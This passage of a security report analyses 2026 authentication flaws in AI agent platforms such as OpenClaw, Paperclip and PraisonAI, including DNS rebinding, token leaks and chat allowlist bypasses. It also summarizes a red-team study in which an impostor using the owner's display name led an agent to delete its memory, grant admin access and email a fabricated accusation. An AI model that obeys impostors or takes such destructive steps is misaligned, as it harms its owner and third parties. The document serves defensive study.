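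The credential also has to be secret. Shriki scanned 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the public internet and found that 9.6% (294, according to Corgea) either accepted LiteLLM's default master key or required no authentication. That rate may not hold for servers on private networks. Because default keys are publicly known, a start-up check that only confirms a key is set would pass a server that anyone can enter. The check should also reject blank values, the product's default key and any example key from its documentation.

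If a platform allows anonymous use at all, it should give unauthenticated callers the lowest permission level. LiteLLM used to give every caller administrator rights when the owner had not configured authentication, but its developers have since changed this.

A program can't always detect whether it is exposed. Inside a container, it usually has to listen on all the container's addresses for a published port to work, and it may not be able to detect whether the owner has published the port. The safest choice is for container images always to require a credential. A server that listens only on loopback can also be public if a reverse proxy or tunnel on the same machine forwards requests to it, and checking the listening address won't reveal this.

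### The objection that this makes first use harder

Developers have understandable reasons to leave authentication off. Someone trying a new platform wants to see an agent answer a question, and may give up if the first response is an error about a missing token. Every extra step also means more documentation to write and more support requests to answer. Paperclip kept open registration after its 2026 fixes because its onboarding depended on it.

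The platform can avoid most of this difficulty by creating a long random token when it first starts and saving it in a file that only the owner's account can read. A command-line client on the same computer can read the token from that file, so the user never has to type it. The web console can receive it through a one-time link that the server prints at start-up. A new user then needs no more steps than before, and each installation has a different token.

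Setup is harder for people who start with a container or a remote server, because they have to find the token in a log or set one in advance, and then give it to each client. This is a little extra work for someone who is already choosing ports and storage, though it will still put some people off. Leaving the server open is worse because an open server works normally for its owner, who may not learn of the problem until someone else has used it.

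Some owners have good reasons to turn authentication off, such as a proxy in front of the platform that already identifies every caller. They should be able to do this through an explicit setting whose name makes the consequence clear. The platform can also log a warning at each start. The setting shouldn't appear in sample configurations, since people copy those without reading every line. A sample configuration was one of the ways PraisonAI's unauthenticated server could be exposed to a network.

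An upgrade that turns authentication on may disrupt existing users more than new ones, because scripts that never sent a token will stop working, possibly overnight when nobody is watching. Developers can reduce the disruption by creating a token during the upgrade and listing the clients that have been connecting without one. If the server is reachable from the internet, a long transition period in which the token is optional also gives intruders more time. A reasonable compromise is to require the token immediately on exposed addresses and allow a short transition on loopback.

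## Protecting local interfaces from web pages and other programs

Relaxing access checks for loopback connections is safe only if no attacker can reach the server that way. In 2026, researchers showed that a web page could reach OpenClaw and Paperclip over loopback and take control of their agents, even when neither server accepted connections from other computers.

### Why local servers trust their callers

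Command-line and desktop agents often run a small server on the user's computer so that several programs can control the same agent. OpenClaw's command line, Mac app and web console, for example, share one set of conversations, settings and connected devices. OpenClaw's server, called the gateway, manages these and keeps running when the user closes a terminal or browser tab.

Developers usually make such a server listen on loopback. Other computers can't connect to that address directly, so it seems reasonable to assume that every request comes from a program the user has started. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's gateway relaxed several checks for local connections because of this assumption.

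The assumption that local connections can be trusted is weak on a computer with several user accounts, since a program running under any of them can normally connect to a loopback port. More often, it fails as it did in Paperclip's local mode, because a script on any site the user visits can connect to localhost through the browser, and the connection reaches the server from a local address.

### What the browser blocks and what it allows

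Browsers limit such scripts with the same-origin policy. An origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port, so two servers on one computer have different origins if they use different ports. A script from one origin can't read another origin's replies unless the other server permits it. The browser may still send some simple requests and withhold only the reply, so an attack can succeed if the request itself does the damage. MDN's *Local network access* gives the example of a page that changes the settings of a home router.

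The same-origin policy doesn't cover WebSockets, which are connections that stay open and carry messages in both directions. A web page can open one to localhost and read the replies. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026; RCE is remote code execution, or running commands on someone else's computer) notes that the server has to decide whether to accept the connection. The server can check the Origin header, in which the browser names the page's origin and which the page's script can't change. A server that ignores this header lets any page connect to it.

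DNS rebinding gets around the same-origin policy for ordinary HTTP requests too, because the browser compares host names and the attacker controls which address their domain resolves to. *Local Network Access Standard* (Van Ieperen, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The domain first resolves to the attacker's server, which delivers the page. The DNS answer expires quickly, and when the page's script makes another request to the same domain, the new answer is a local address. The protocol, name and port haven't changed, so the browser lets the script read the local server's replies as if they came from the attacker's site.

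DNS rebinding attacks are older than AI agents. Van Ieperen recounts a 2017 case involving Transmission, a file-sharing program with a background server and a setting for a command to run after each download. A web page could use DNS rebinding to reach the server and change that setting. Agent platforms are attractive targets because their local servers can also be made to run commands.

### Paperclip's local mode

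Oasis Security demonstrated the flaw in Paperclip's local mode, GHSA-x8hx-rhr2-9rf7, with a variant of DNS rebinding in which the attacker's domain resolved to both the attacker's server and loopback. After delivering the page, the attacker's server stopped answering, so the browser fell back to the loopback address. The attacker had to serve the page from Paperclip's default port, because browsers treat a different port as a different origin.

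Paperclip treated every local request as the administrator's, so a web page could act as the administrator without stealing a password or cookie. This flaw has a severity score of 9.6. A developer only had to open the page, which then imported a company containing an agent that runs a command and woke the agent. The attack didn't need Paperclip's separate import flaw, because administrators are allowed to import companies.

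The attack could be detected from the Host header of the HTTP requests, which gives the name of the server the browser is trying to contact. Here it contained the attacker's domain, but Paperclip accepted any name in this mode. Since version 0.3.1, it has rejected unfamiliar names. The developers also restricted which adapters certain imports can use, and Paperclip can now hold imported agents for approval. These changes limit what an intruder can do after getting past the host-name check.

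The flaw received a CVE number in August and is listed in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, as *CVE-2026-77087* (2026). The entry labels it "missing authorization", although Paperclip's mistake concerned the caller's identity, so a reviewer who searches only for authentication weaknesses could miss it.

### CVE-2026-25253 and ClawJacked

Two OpenClaw flaws let a web page take over a gateway on loopback, and some publications treat them as one. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, call CVE-2026-25253 ClawJacked. TechRadar's *'A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance'* uses that name for CVE-2026-32025, which Oasis Security found later. The original advisories describe different mistakes and fixes.

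| | CVE-2026-25253 | ClawJacked (CVE-2026-32025) |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got the credential | The web console sent it to the attacker | A web page guessed it |
| Who was exposed | Users who had signed in to the web console | Owners with a guessable gateway password |
| First fixed version | 2026.1.29 | 2026.2.25 |
| CVSS 3 score | 8.8 | 7.5 |

CVE-2026-25253 was a flaw in the web console. According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the console accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected immediately and sent the user's stored token. A link could make it send the token to an attacker's server, even if the user's gateway listened only on loopback, because the browser made the outbound connection.

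An attacker with the stolen token couldn't reach a gateway on loopback directly from the internet. But depthfirst found that the gateway didn't check the Origin header on WebSocket connections, so a hostile page could connect to it through the victim's browser and present the token. The token carried the administrator scope, so the page could then change the gateway's configuration.

OpenClaw's fix makes the console ask the user to confirm a new gateway address, so it no longer sends the token silently. The fix does not add an Origin check. The advisory lists the affected package under OpenClaw's earlier name, Clawdbot, so an owner searching an inventory for "openclaw" may not find it. depthfirst advises anyone whose token may have leaked to upgrade and replace the token.

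ClawJacked let a web page guess the gateway's password, so it didn't depend on a leak. By late February, the gateway checked the origin of connections from its own web console, but OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) explains that it didn't check some other types of client. A page could connect as one of those and start guessing. The gateway normally limited wrong guesses, but it exempted loopback connections. Oasis Security reports that the gateway neither counted nor logged failed attempts over loopback, and measured hundreds of guesses a second from a script in a browser. Once the page had the password, the gateway approved the page as a new device without asking the user.

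With the exemption, a page making 300 guesses a second could try 100,000 common passwords in under six minutes. If the gateway allowed only ten failures a minute, the same list would take about a week, and the user would probably have closed the page by then. A random string of 12 letters and digits is safe at either speed because it has 62^12, or about 3 × 10^21, possible values, and trying them all at 300 a second would take more than 300 billion years.

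Exempting loopback connections from the limit on password guesses prevents a script with an old password from locking the owner out. Version 2026.2.25 removes the exemption for browser connections, checks the origin of more types of client and no longer approves their devices silently. The advisory mentions the new limit only for browsers, so another program on the computer may still be able to guess passwords without limit.

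Oasis Security calls the result equivalent to a full compromise of the developer's computer, while OpenClaw calls the flaw "serious, but conditional" in its advisory. Both descriptions are fair. Gateways listened on loopback by default and people open unfamiliar pages every day, so in practice an owner's safety depended on the strength of the password. Gateways that used a long random token instead of a password weren't exposed to guessing.

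Someone who confuses the two flaws might upgrade only to 2026.1.29 and assume both are fixed. An owner who used a weak password on a version before 2026.2.25 should also change it and remove unfamiliar devices, because the missing log entries make it hard to rule out an intrusion.

### A header that made remote callers look local

In PraisonAI, a caller elsewhere on the network could pretend to be local. One of its APIs lets other software run the owner's agents, and the owner can turn off authentication for that API. An earlier fix was meant to allow unauthenticated access only when the server listened on loopback. But OSV's *CVE-2026-61435* (2026) shows that the code checked each request's Host header instead. A remote caller could put the loopback address in that header, then list and run the agents without a token.

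OffSeq's *CVE-2026-61435* (2026), which reproduces the advisory, includes the faulty function. If a request contained no host name, the function checked a separate setting, and if that was missing too, it defaulted to loopback. So the safeguard also failed open when both values were missing. An ordinary test could easily have missed the main problem, because the server refused requests that named an outside host.

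The flaw affected only owners who had disabled authentication on a server that others could reach. PraisonAI fixed it in version 4.6.78, and OffSeq had no evidence of exploitation as of 28 November 2026. The advisory says the server should take its listening address from its own start-up settings or from the socket, neither of which the caller can alter.

Paperclip's fix also relies on the Host header, but only to refuse requests. This is safe because the browser writes the header in a DNS rebinding attack, so an unfamiliar name is good evidence of a hostile page. A server should never grant permission based on the header, because other programs can write any name in it.

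### Similar flaws in helper servers

Agents often depend on smaller local servers that need the same protection. OpenClaw's Browser Relay, for example, connects the agent to tabs in the user's own browser. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23535* reports that the relay checked only whether a connection came from loopback, and neither required a secret nor blocked connections from web pages. If the relay's extension was active, a hostile page could steal session cookies and run scripts in other tabs, which put any website where the user was signed in at risk.

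Some of the MCP tools that coding agents use run as local HTTP servers. Advisory GHSA-rjr6-rcgv-9m7m, republished by GCVE (2026), describes a flaw in the Ruby library for building these servers. The library's HTTP component did not check the Host or Origin header, so servers built with it were open to DNS rebinding unless the developer added a defence. Van Ieperen describes a related flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP connections, where poor authentication and DNS rebinding together let a web page run commands. An inventory of a developer's computer should include these local servers and testing tools, even if the developer uses them only for testing.

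### Checking the Origin and Host headers

The server should compare the Host and Origin headers with a short, fixed list of its own names and ports. Comparing the headers only with each other isn't enough, because after DNS rebinding both contain the attacker's domain and match.

A local server needs to check both the Host and Origin headers. When a web page opens a WebSocket directly to localhost, the Host header is correct, and only the Origin header shows which site the page came from. After DNS rebinding, the browser treats the script's requests as same-origin and may omit the Origin header from some of them, so the server has to rely on the Host header.

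An origin check has to require an exact match. Van Ieperen cites ASUS driver software that accepted any origin containing the company's domain name, including a longer domain that an attacker could register.

Exceptions can also defeat the origin check. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) describes how OpenClaw skipped the check if a connection carried headers from a proxy. If the owner relied on a proxy to sign people in, a hostile page could connect with the victim's identity and obtain the administrator scope. The page needed no secret because the proxy supplied the proof of identity. Since version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw checks the origin of every WebSocket connection from a browser, including those that come through a proxy.

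Neither header protects a server from other programs on the computer, which can set any headers they need. The server also can't require an Origin header from every client, since command-line clients don't normally send one.

### Requiring a secret on localhost

Requiring a secret blocks callers that don't know it, whether they are web pages or programs running under another account. The secret should be random, and each client should have to send it explicitly. A cookie alone is less suitable because the browser may automatically attach it to a connection that another site's page opened.

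Clients also need to check who will receive the secret before sending it. According to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-22174*, OpenClaw included its gateway token when it checked whether Chrome's debugging interface was available on a local port. Another program listening on that port could capture the token and use it to access the gateway. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.22. The web console in CVE-2026-25253 similarly sent a token before anyone had confirmed the recipient.

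A malicious program running under the user's own account can still read the token if the command-line client reads it from a file.

### Using sockets with file permissions

A command-line client doesn't need a network port. On Linux and macOS, it can connect through a Unix domain socket, which appears in the file system and has an owner and permissions. If the socket is in a folder that only the user's account can open, ordinary programs under other accounts can't connect. Web pages can't either, because browsers don't let scripts open this kind of socket. Windows offers named pipes with similar access rules.

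The server can also use the operating system to identify the account at the other end of the connection. This is much better evidence of who is connecting than a loopback address, but it doesn't distinguish the user's own client from malware running under the same account.

However, a web console can't connect this way. A platform can use the socket for its command line and desktop app and open a loopback port only while the console is in use. That port still needs a random token and both header checks, but it is exposed for less time.

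### Browser restrictions in 2026

Browsers now ask for permission before a public website connects to a local or loopback address. According to Visualware (2026), a maker of network-testing software affected by the change, Chrome introduced this prompt for ordinary requests in version 142 (October 2025) and for WebSockets in version 147 (April 2026). When Oasis Security published ClawJacked in February 2026, the standard version of Chrome therefore didn't yet ask for permission for WebSocket connections, which ClawJacked used.

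Firefox followed later. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a gradual rollout in desktop versions 151 to 153, and Linuxiac's *Firefox 154 Adds WebSocket Local Network Protection and New AI Controls* reports that version 154 extended the protection to WebSockets. Safari's version was still in development in July. *Widen IPAddressSpace to distinguish loopback from other local addresses* (Gower, 2026) says the planned restriction has to be more permissive for loopback than for other local addresses, so Safari may give less protection at the address that agent platforms use most.

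Van Ieperen concludes that these prompts are effective against traditional DNS rebinding if users read them. But in a crawl of 45,000 popular sites, most local requests came from bot-detection scripts, developers' mistakes or attempts to contact an installed program. People who see prompts on ordinary sites may get used to clicking "allow". Companies can remove that choice in Chrome by setting rules that allow or block particular sites, and Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) confirms that these rules also apply to WebSockets. It also notes that Android WebView, which displays web pages inside other apps, doesn't support the restriction.

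Browser permission prompts wouldn't have prevented the token leak in CVE-2026-25253 on a local installation, because the console's own page, served from loopback, connected to a public server, and browsers restrict only connections to a more private address. A prompt could have interrupted the next step, when the hostile page connected to the gateway, but an attacker with the token might reach the gateway another way. Developers also can't control which browser their users have or how they respond to a prompt, so a local server needs its own checks even when the browser shows one.

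## Identifying people who write through chat applications

A local server can require a secret from every client, but a chat adapter has no direct connection to the person who writes to it. Telegram or Slack has already signed that person in, and the adapter receives only what the service passes on. The adapter has to check that the message came from the service and that the owner has approved the sender. In 2026, researchers found OpenClaw adapters that failed at one or the other of these checks.

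### What the platform knows about a sender

A chat service gives each new account an identifier, which stays the same for as long as the account exists. On Telegram it is a number such as 123456789. The account also has names that its holder can change. A display name needn't be unique, so two people in one workspace can both appear as "Alice". A username such as @alice belongs to one account at a time, but the holder can give it up, after which someone else can take it.

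| Service | Fixed identifier | Changeable name |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Numeric user ID | Username, display name |
| Nextcloud Talk | User ID (`actor.id`) | Display name (`actor.name`) |
| Discord | User ID | Display name |
| Slack | User ID | Display name |
| Matrix | Full user ID, including the home server | Display name |

The adapter has to compare the whole identifier, including the server, because Matrix is a network of independently run servers and two people on different servers can have the same user name. OSV's *OpenClaw has a Matrix allowlist bypass via displayName and cross-homeserver localpart matching* (2026) describes configurations in which OpenClaw ignored the server, so a stranger on another server with an approved sender's name could pass as that sender.

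People often put names in allowlists because identifiers are awkward to use. Few people know their own numeric Telegram ID, and a typing error in a long number is hard to spot. Pairing avoids the typing. The adapter sends a code to an unknown sender, and once the owner approves the code, the adapter can store the identifier that came with the sender's message. OpenClaw's codes expire after an hour, and each channel holds at most three pending requests. The owner still needs to ask the person by some other means whether the code is theirs, since anyone can message a bot and claim to be someone else.

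### Two allowlists that accepted names

Nextcloud Talk, the chat program of the self-hosted office suite Nextcloud, sends OpenClaw both the sender's identifier and their display name. Suwansathit and colleagues show that OpenClaw's plugin first looked for the identifier on the allowlist and, if it wasn't there, looked for the display name. If the owner had listed the identifier `alice`, any other user who could write to the agent could have gained access by changing their display name to "alice".

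An owner who had listed identifiers correctly was therefore still vulnerable. OSV's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026), the entry for GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3. The flaw affected only people who had installed the optional Nextcloud Talk plugin, and the developers fixed it in version 2026.2.6 of the plugin.

The fix mostly removes code. The function that checks the allowlist no longer receives the display name, so it can't use that name by mistake. The developers also removed "name" from the kinds of match the function can report. Because OpenClaw is written in TypeScript, any code that still expects a match by name now causes an error before the program runs.

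The Telegram adapter had a similar flaw, GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf. It checked the owner's list for the sender's numeric ID and then for their username, ignoring case and the @ sign. If an owner listed @alice and Alice later gave up that username, whoever took it next could write to the agent. Since version 2026.2.14, the adapter has accepted only numeric IDs.

OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026) scores the Telegram flaw at 6.9, on the same version of the severity scale as Nextcloud Talk's 9.3. The lower score is reasonable because the Telegram flaw mattered only to owners who had listed usernames, and an attacker had to wait for one of those usernames to become free. The Nextcloud Talk attack involved copying a display name, which takes a few seconds.

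OpenClaw's own tests were written to expect the Telegram behaviour. One test sent a group message from a username on the allowlist and passed if the adapter let it through. Running the tests therefore confirmed that matching by username worked but could not reveal that it was unsafe. The developers renamed the test and reversed its expected result, so it now fails if such a message gets through.

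### Converting old settings to identifiers

Refusing usernames would have locked out people whom owners had approved. The developers therefore extended a repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, to look up each listed username on Telegram and replace it with the account's numeric ID. The command needs the bot's Telegram token and the lookup can fail, so OpenClaw's security audit also warns about any usernames that remain.

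This conversion can record the wrong person's number, because Telegram can only report who holds a username today. If @alice changed hands last year, the command will record the new holder's number, and the mistake will remain even if that person later changes username. An owner should compare each new number with the one on a message that the approved person is known to have sent.

A one-time conversion carries this risk only once, but some adapters repeated the conversion every time they started. VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* reports that the adapters for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams could turn names on the allowlist into identifiers at start-up. Someone who took an approved person's display name before a restart could get their own identifier onto the list. The adapter then compared identifiers, as it should, but with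 the wrong one. A reviewer who read only the code that handles incoming messages would have found nothing wrong.

One OpenClaw installation can use several Telegram accounts, each with its own allowlist. According to advisory GHSA-f693-58pc-2gfr, republished by GitLab (2026), the code that converted an older allowlist format gave people approved for the default account access to all the named accounts as well. For example, a person approved only for a family bot on the default account might have been able to write to a work bot on a named account.

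### Whether separate adapters explain the pattern

Suwansathit and colleagues sort 35 advisories about OpenClaw's chat channels by type of mistake. Thirteen involve ways to get past an allowlist, 10 involve messages that the adapter accepted without properly checking where they came from, and 12 involve leaked credentials and outside content that reached the agent. These figures come from the earlier of the paper's two snapshots, taken in February 2026. By mid-April, the full collection had grown to 470 advisories, 119 of them about channels, so the breakdown covers less than a third of the channel advisories.

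The paper argues that the allowlist mistake kept recurring because the adapters were written separately and had no shared function for identifying senders. Each developer followed the documentation of one chat service and had to choose between a readable name and an identifier, and many chose the name. The paper concludes that a shared function, audited once, would have prevented all 13 bypasses.

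The mistake kept turning up in adapters that the February fixes didn't touch, as we would expect if this is right. In June, OSV's *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Discord Display Names in allowFrom* (2026) and *Mutable Display Name Binding in Zalo allowFrom Policy* (2026) reported it in the Discord and Zalo adapters. In July, advisory GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86, republished by OSV (2026), reported it in the Slack adapter. OpenClaw fixed Slack and Zalo in version 2026.5.3 and Discord in 2026.5.7. According to VPN Central, these findings came from a tool that used several earlier OpenClaw advisories to search for the same mistakes elsewhere in the code. The search for this mistake flagged five adapters, while the other searches found nothing.

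Separate authorship can't fully explain the mistake, because two adapters repeated it after OpenClaw had repaired them. The developers fixed matching by display name in Matrix in February, but an advisory that Corgea reproduces and GitLab dates to July reported it again. In Nextcloud Talk, the February fix covered people but not rooms. According to advisory GHSA-xhq5-45pm-2gjr, republished by GitLab (2026) in March, the plugin still recognised approved rooms by their names, which other rooms could share, instead of by a fixed token. The developers who first repaired these adapters knew about the problem but fixed it only where it had been reported.

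The 13 advisories are also less alike than the paper suggests. It counts an iMessage flaw among the cases of changeable names, but GCVE's *OpenClaw iMessage group allowlist authorization inherited DM pairing-store identities* (2026) describes an adapter that identified the sender correctly and then accepted an approval for private messages as permission to use the agent in a group. A shared function for identifying senders wouldn't have prevented that. A Discord flaw on the list is closer to the pattern. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw has a Discord allowFrom slug-collision authorization bypass* (2026), OpenClaw simplified names before comparing them, so two different names could become identical.

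Shared code can also spread a mistake. Several channels confused private approvals with group approvals, and *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm*, an analysis by the security company Miggo, traces one case to a common function and its channel-specific variants, including Mattermost's. But shared code also makes such mistakes easier to repair. Corgea's *OpenClaw has Signal group allowlist authorization bypass via DM pairing-store leakage* explains that when the same confusion appeared in Signal, the developers corrected it in code that Signal shares with other channels.

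On balance the paper's recommendation is sound, but a shared function isn't enough if adapters can bypass it. At the time of the paper's analysis, OpenClaw already had a shared file for allowlists, but the Telegram and Nextcloud Talk adapters still had their own matching functions. A stricter design would let an adapter submit a sender only as a service, an account on that service and a fixed identifier, with no field for a name. Someone who knows the chat service would still have to choose the right identifier, but a reviewer could check that choice in one place per adapter.

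By May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation told developers of new channels to use shared functions for authorizing senders instead of writing their own. It listed 14 existing channels that used these functions, not including Telegram, Slack or Matrix.

### Checking that a message came from the chat service

A fixed identifier is not a secret. For example, other members of a Discord server can look up a person's user ID, so an attacker who can forge a whole message can put the owner's identifier in it.

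How an adapter receives messages determines whether they can be forged. Some adapters connect to the chat service and fetch new messages, so the messages come from a known server. Others use a webhook, a web address to which the service sends each message as it arrives. That address usually has to be open to the internet, and anyone who finds it can send a request that looks like a message, so the adapter needs a way to check that each request came from the service.

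Many services solve this with a signature, which works as follows:

1. When the owner sets up the webhook, the service and the adapter agree on a long random secret.
2. For each message, the service combines the current time with the exact text of the request and computes a signature from these and the secret.
3. It sends the request, the time and the signature, but never the secret.
4. The adapter computes the signature again from what it received and refuses the request if the two differ.
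5. It also refuses the request if the time is more than a few minutes old.

The usual formula for the signature is HMAC, which relies on a hash function such as SHA-256. A hash function turns any text into a short string that changes completely if the text changes at all. In outline:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ m))

Here H is the hash function, K is the secret padded to a set length, and m is the message with its time. a and b are two published constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The formula hashes twice because a single pass is unsafe with some hash functions, including SHA-256. If the signature were just H(K ‖ m), someone who had seen one signed message could add text to the end and compute a valid signature for the longer version without knowing the secret. With HMAC and SHA-256, a random guess at the signature has a 1 in 2^256 chance of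 being right.

The timestamp limits replay attacks, in which an attacker captures a genuine request and resends it. The copy's signature is still valid, so without a time limit the attacker could repeat an instruction to the agent months later. The timestamp has to be part of the signed text, or the attacker could replace it. A copy sent within the permitted few minutes would still pass, so a well-designed adapter also records recent messages and ignores repeats.

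The adapter should compute the signature from the request exactly as it arrived, before any other code interprets it. If the server first reads the message into a data structure and writes it out again, a change in spacing will make a genuine signature fail, and a developer may be tempted to turn the check off.

Telegram doesn't sign its webhook requests, but it can include a secret token chosen by the owner, which protects the adapter as long as nobody else learns it. According to advisory GHSA-fhvm-j76f-qmjv, republished by GitLab (2026), OpenClaw accepted Telegram webhook requests even if the owner had set no token. A stranger could then forge a message with any sender's ID number and might get past the allowlist to run privileged bot commands. GitLab also lists a case in which OpenClaw could fail to apply a secret the owner had set for a Telegram account.

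Some of the 10 webhook failures Suwansathit and colleagues counted came from deliberate exceptions. The adapter for Twilio, a telephone and messaging service, had an option to skip the signature check for requests that arrived over loopback, which the documentation called "less secure". By contrast, the adapter for Telnyx, a similar service, was missing the check altogether.

The exception for local requests also turned off the check for requests from the internet, including forged ones, when they arrived through a tunnel. People who run webhooks at home typically use a tunnel, which passes requests from a public server to the adapter over loopback, so every request appears to be local. A reverse proxy on the same machine has the same effect.

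Wanting such an exception is understandable because some services include the webhook's public address in the signed text, and a server behind a proxy may detect a different address, compute a different signature and refuse genuine messages. The owner can solve this and keep the check in place by configuring the adapter with the webhook's public address. OpenClaw's fix for Twilio deleted the exception.

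### Linking a chat sender to a company account

A company often needs to match the chat account that sent a message to an employee's account in another system, because the permissions belong to that second account. ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for IT support and other internal work. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, accepts messages from Slack, Microsoft Teams and other programs through an API and carries out each request under the ServiceNow account that it has linked to the sender.

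AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* describes a flaw in how ServiceNow's Virtual Agent linked senders to employee accounts. AppOmni, a security company, named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). Every program that connects to Virtual Agent identifies itself with a secret. When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it shipped them with the same secret for every customer and never changed it. These connections also matched a sender to an employee's account by email address alone, and they took the address from the request itself. Anyone who had the secret and knew an employee's email address could act as that employee without a password, single sign-on or multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

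AppOmni considered this impersonation a fairly small risk by itself, since the replies went to a web address the attacker didn't control. The risk became serious because the same API could start AI agents. One agent that ServiceNow supplied with the product could create records in any table, and AppOmni used it to create an administrator account.

In MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the vulnerability, ServiceNow confirms that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. The company scores the flaw at 9.3. AppOmni reported it on 23 October 2025. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, ServiceNow fixed most of the installations it hosts on 30 October and had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before then. Customers who host the software themselves had to install the update. ServiceNow published its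 advisory on 12 January 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026).

AppOmni says ServiceNow's immediate response was to change the secrets and remove the powerful agent. That stopped the demonstrated attack, but customers can build their own connections and agents with the same weaknesses. AppOmni advises them to require MFA when someone links an account. It also warns that choosing MFA in the settings has no effect unless the linking script performs the check.

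A separate secret for each customer would have kept strangers out, but it would not have reliably linked chat users to employee accounts. The secret identifies the program that delivers the messages, and whoever controls that program could still claim that a message came from any employee. It would be safer for the bot to send each new user a private sign-in link. Once the person has signed in to their company account in the usual way, the platform can store that account with their fixed chat identifier and ignore email addresses from then on. This takes each employee a minute or so, once, and gives the company a record that it can delete when somebody leaves.

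### An impostor with the owner's name

If an owner lets other people write to their agent, the system has to distinguish the owner's messages from everyone else's. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the language model has to tell them apart. They ran OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines and gave them email accounts, files they could edit and unrestricted use of the command line. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail, mostly over the chat service Discord.

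One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and had an owner called Chris. A researcher who was not the owner asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again, because the user ID on the messages hadn't changed.

Next, the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. The earlier conversation wasn't available there, so Ash had no record of the suspicious requests. It accepted the researcher as Chris based on the display name and the tone of the messages. On the researcher's instructions, it began to shut itself down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its name and gave the researcher administrative access.

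The paper demonstrates the trick on only one agent and gives no success rate, so it can't show how often the trick would work or whether it would work on another model. It worked on Ash again after the two weeks ended, when a researcher posing as Chris got the agent to email a made-up accusation against a named person to its entire contact list.

The fault in this experiment was that the model had to work out who the owner was. The experiment doesn't reveal a fault in OpenClaw's allowlist, since the researchers had deliberately let people other than the owners write to the agents. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's fixed Discord ID to the agent's standing instructions, so that the model can compare IDs in every channel. They note that this would be harder for an agent that uses many services, some of which may offer no reliable identifier.

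Their suggestion would help, but a persuasive message might still lead the model to skip the comparison. Ordinary code in the adapter can compare the sender's ID with the owner's on every message, and the platform can withhold the owner's tools from everyone else. An impostor would then gain nothing by opening a new private channel, because the comparison doesn't depend on the earlier conversation.

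## Requiring the same permission on every route to an operation

Once a platform knows who is calling, it has to decide whether that caller may perform the requested operation. Two routes that have the same effect need the same permission, because a caller who is refused on one can use the other. For example, if three routes to an operation require an administrator and a fourth accepts contributors, contributors can perform the operation through the fourth.

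Developers who write a separate check for each route can easily break this rule without noticing, because they choose a permission based on what the route appears to do. In Paperclip, importing a file could install an agent that ran commands on the server, and in OpenClaw, a chat message could change the gateway's configuration. Neither route seems to need an administrator's permission, because importing a file looks like moving data and sending a chat message looks like ordinary use.

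### How a stranger could run commands on a Paperclip server

CVE-2026-41679 affected Paperclip servers in authenticated mode that other computers could reach and that had the default registration settings. Sagi Layani of Oasis Security reported it in an advisory, which GCVE's *paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (2026) reproduces. Starting with only a server's address, Layani's script ran a command there in under 30 seconds. It took these steps:

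1. Register an account and sign in.
2. Start a command-line login and approve it from the new account, which produces a lasting API key.
3. Import a company containing an agent that is set to run a command on the server.
4. Wake the agent.

Paperclip has a separate command-line login so that people don't have to type a password into a terminal. The command-line client asks the server for a pending login and receives a key that doesn't work yet. It then opens a page in the user's browser, where the user signs in and approves the request, which activates the key. Anyone could create a pending login, since a client that is still logging in has no credential. Paperclip checked only that the approver was signed in, so a stranger who had just registered could create a pending login and approve it.

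Layani proposed not letting users approve requests they had created. This rule would be hard to enforce because a pending login created without authentication has no user attached to it. It would also block normal logins, in which one person starts the login in a terminal and approves it in a browser, as Paperclip's guide to the feature, *CLI Auth & Board Claim*, still describes. Only an instance administrator can approve a login that asks for instance-administrator access, so people can't use the procedure to give themselves more access than their account has.

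The code excerpts in the advisory suggest that an intruder could have done without the self-approved login, which Oasis Security calls the bridge between open registration and the import route. The approval route had already accepted the new account's browser session as board access, which was all the import route required for a new company. The key probably gave the intruder lasting access rather than extra permissions, since it didn't depend on the browser session. An owner who finds signs of an attack should therefore revoke unfamiliar keys as well as upgrade.

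The missing administrator check was the more serious mistake. Paperclip's code for creating and importing companies was in the same file, fewer than 100 lines apart. The creation route had its own inline administrator check. Other files used a shared function for this check, but this file didn't. The import route checked the caller's access to the target company if that company already existed, but for a new company it checked only for board access.

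When the stranger woke the agent, Paperclip checked whether they had access to the agent's company. The import had just given them that access, so the check worked as intended and let the request through.

### What the reporter proposed and what Paperclip kept

| Step | What Paperclip checked | What Layani proposed | Paperclip's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering | No invitation or email confirmation | Close registration by default and verify email addresses | Kept registration open |
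| Approving a command-line login | That the approver was signed in | Refuse self-approval | Kept self-approval for board access |
| Importing a new company | Board access | Require an instance administrator | Added the check |
| Waking the agent | Access to the agent's company | No change | Kept the check |

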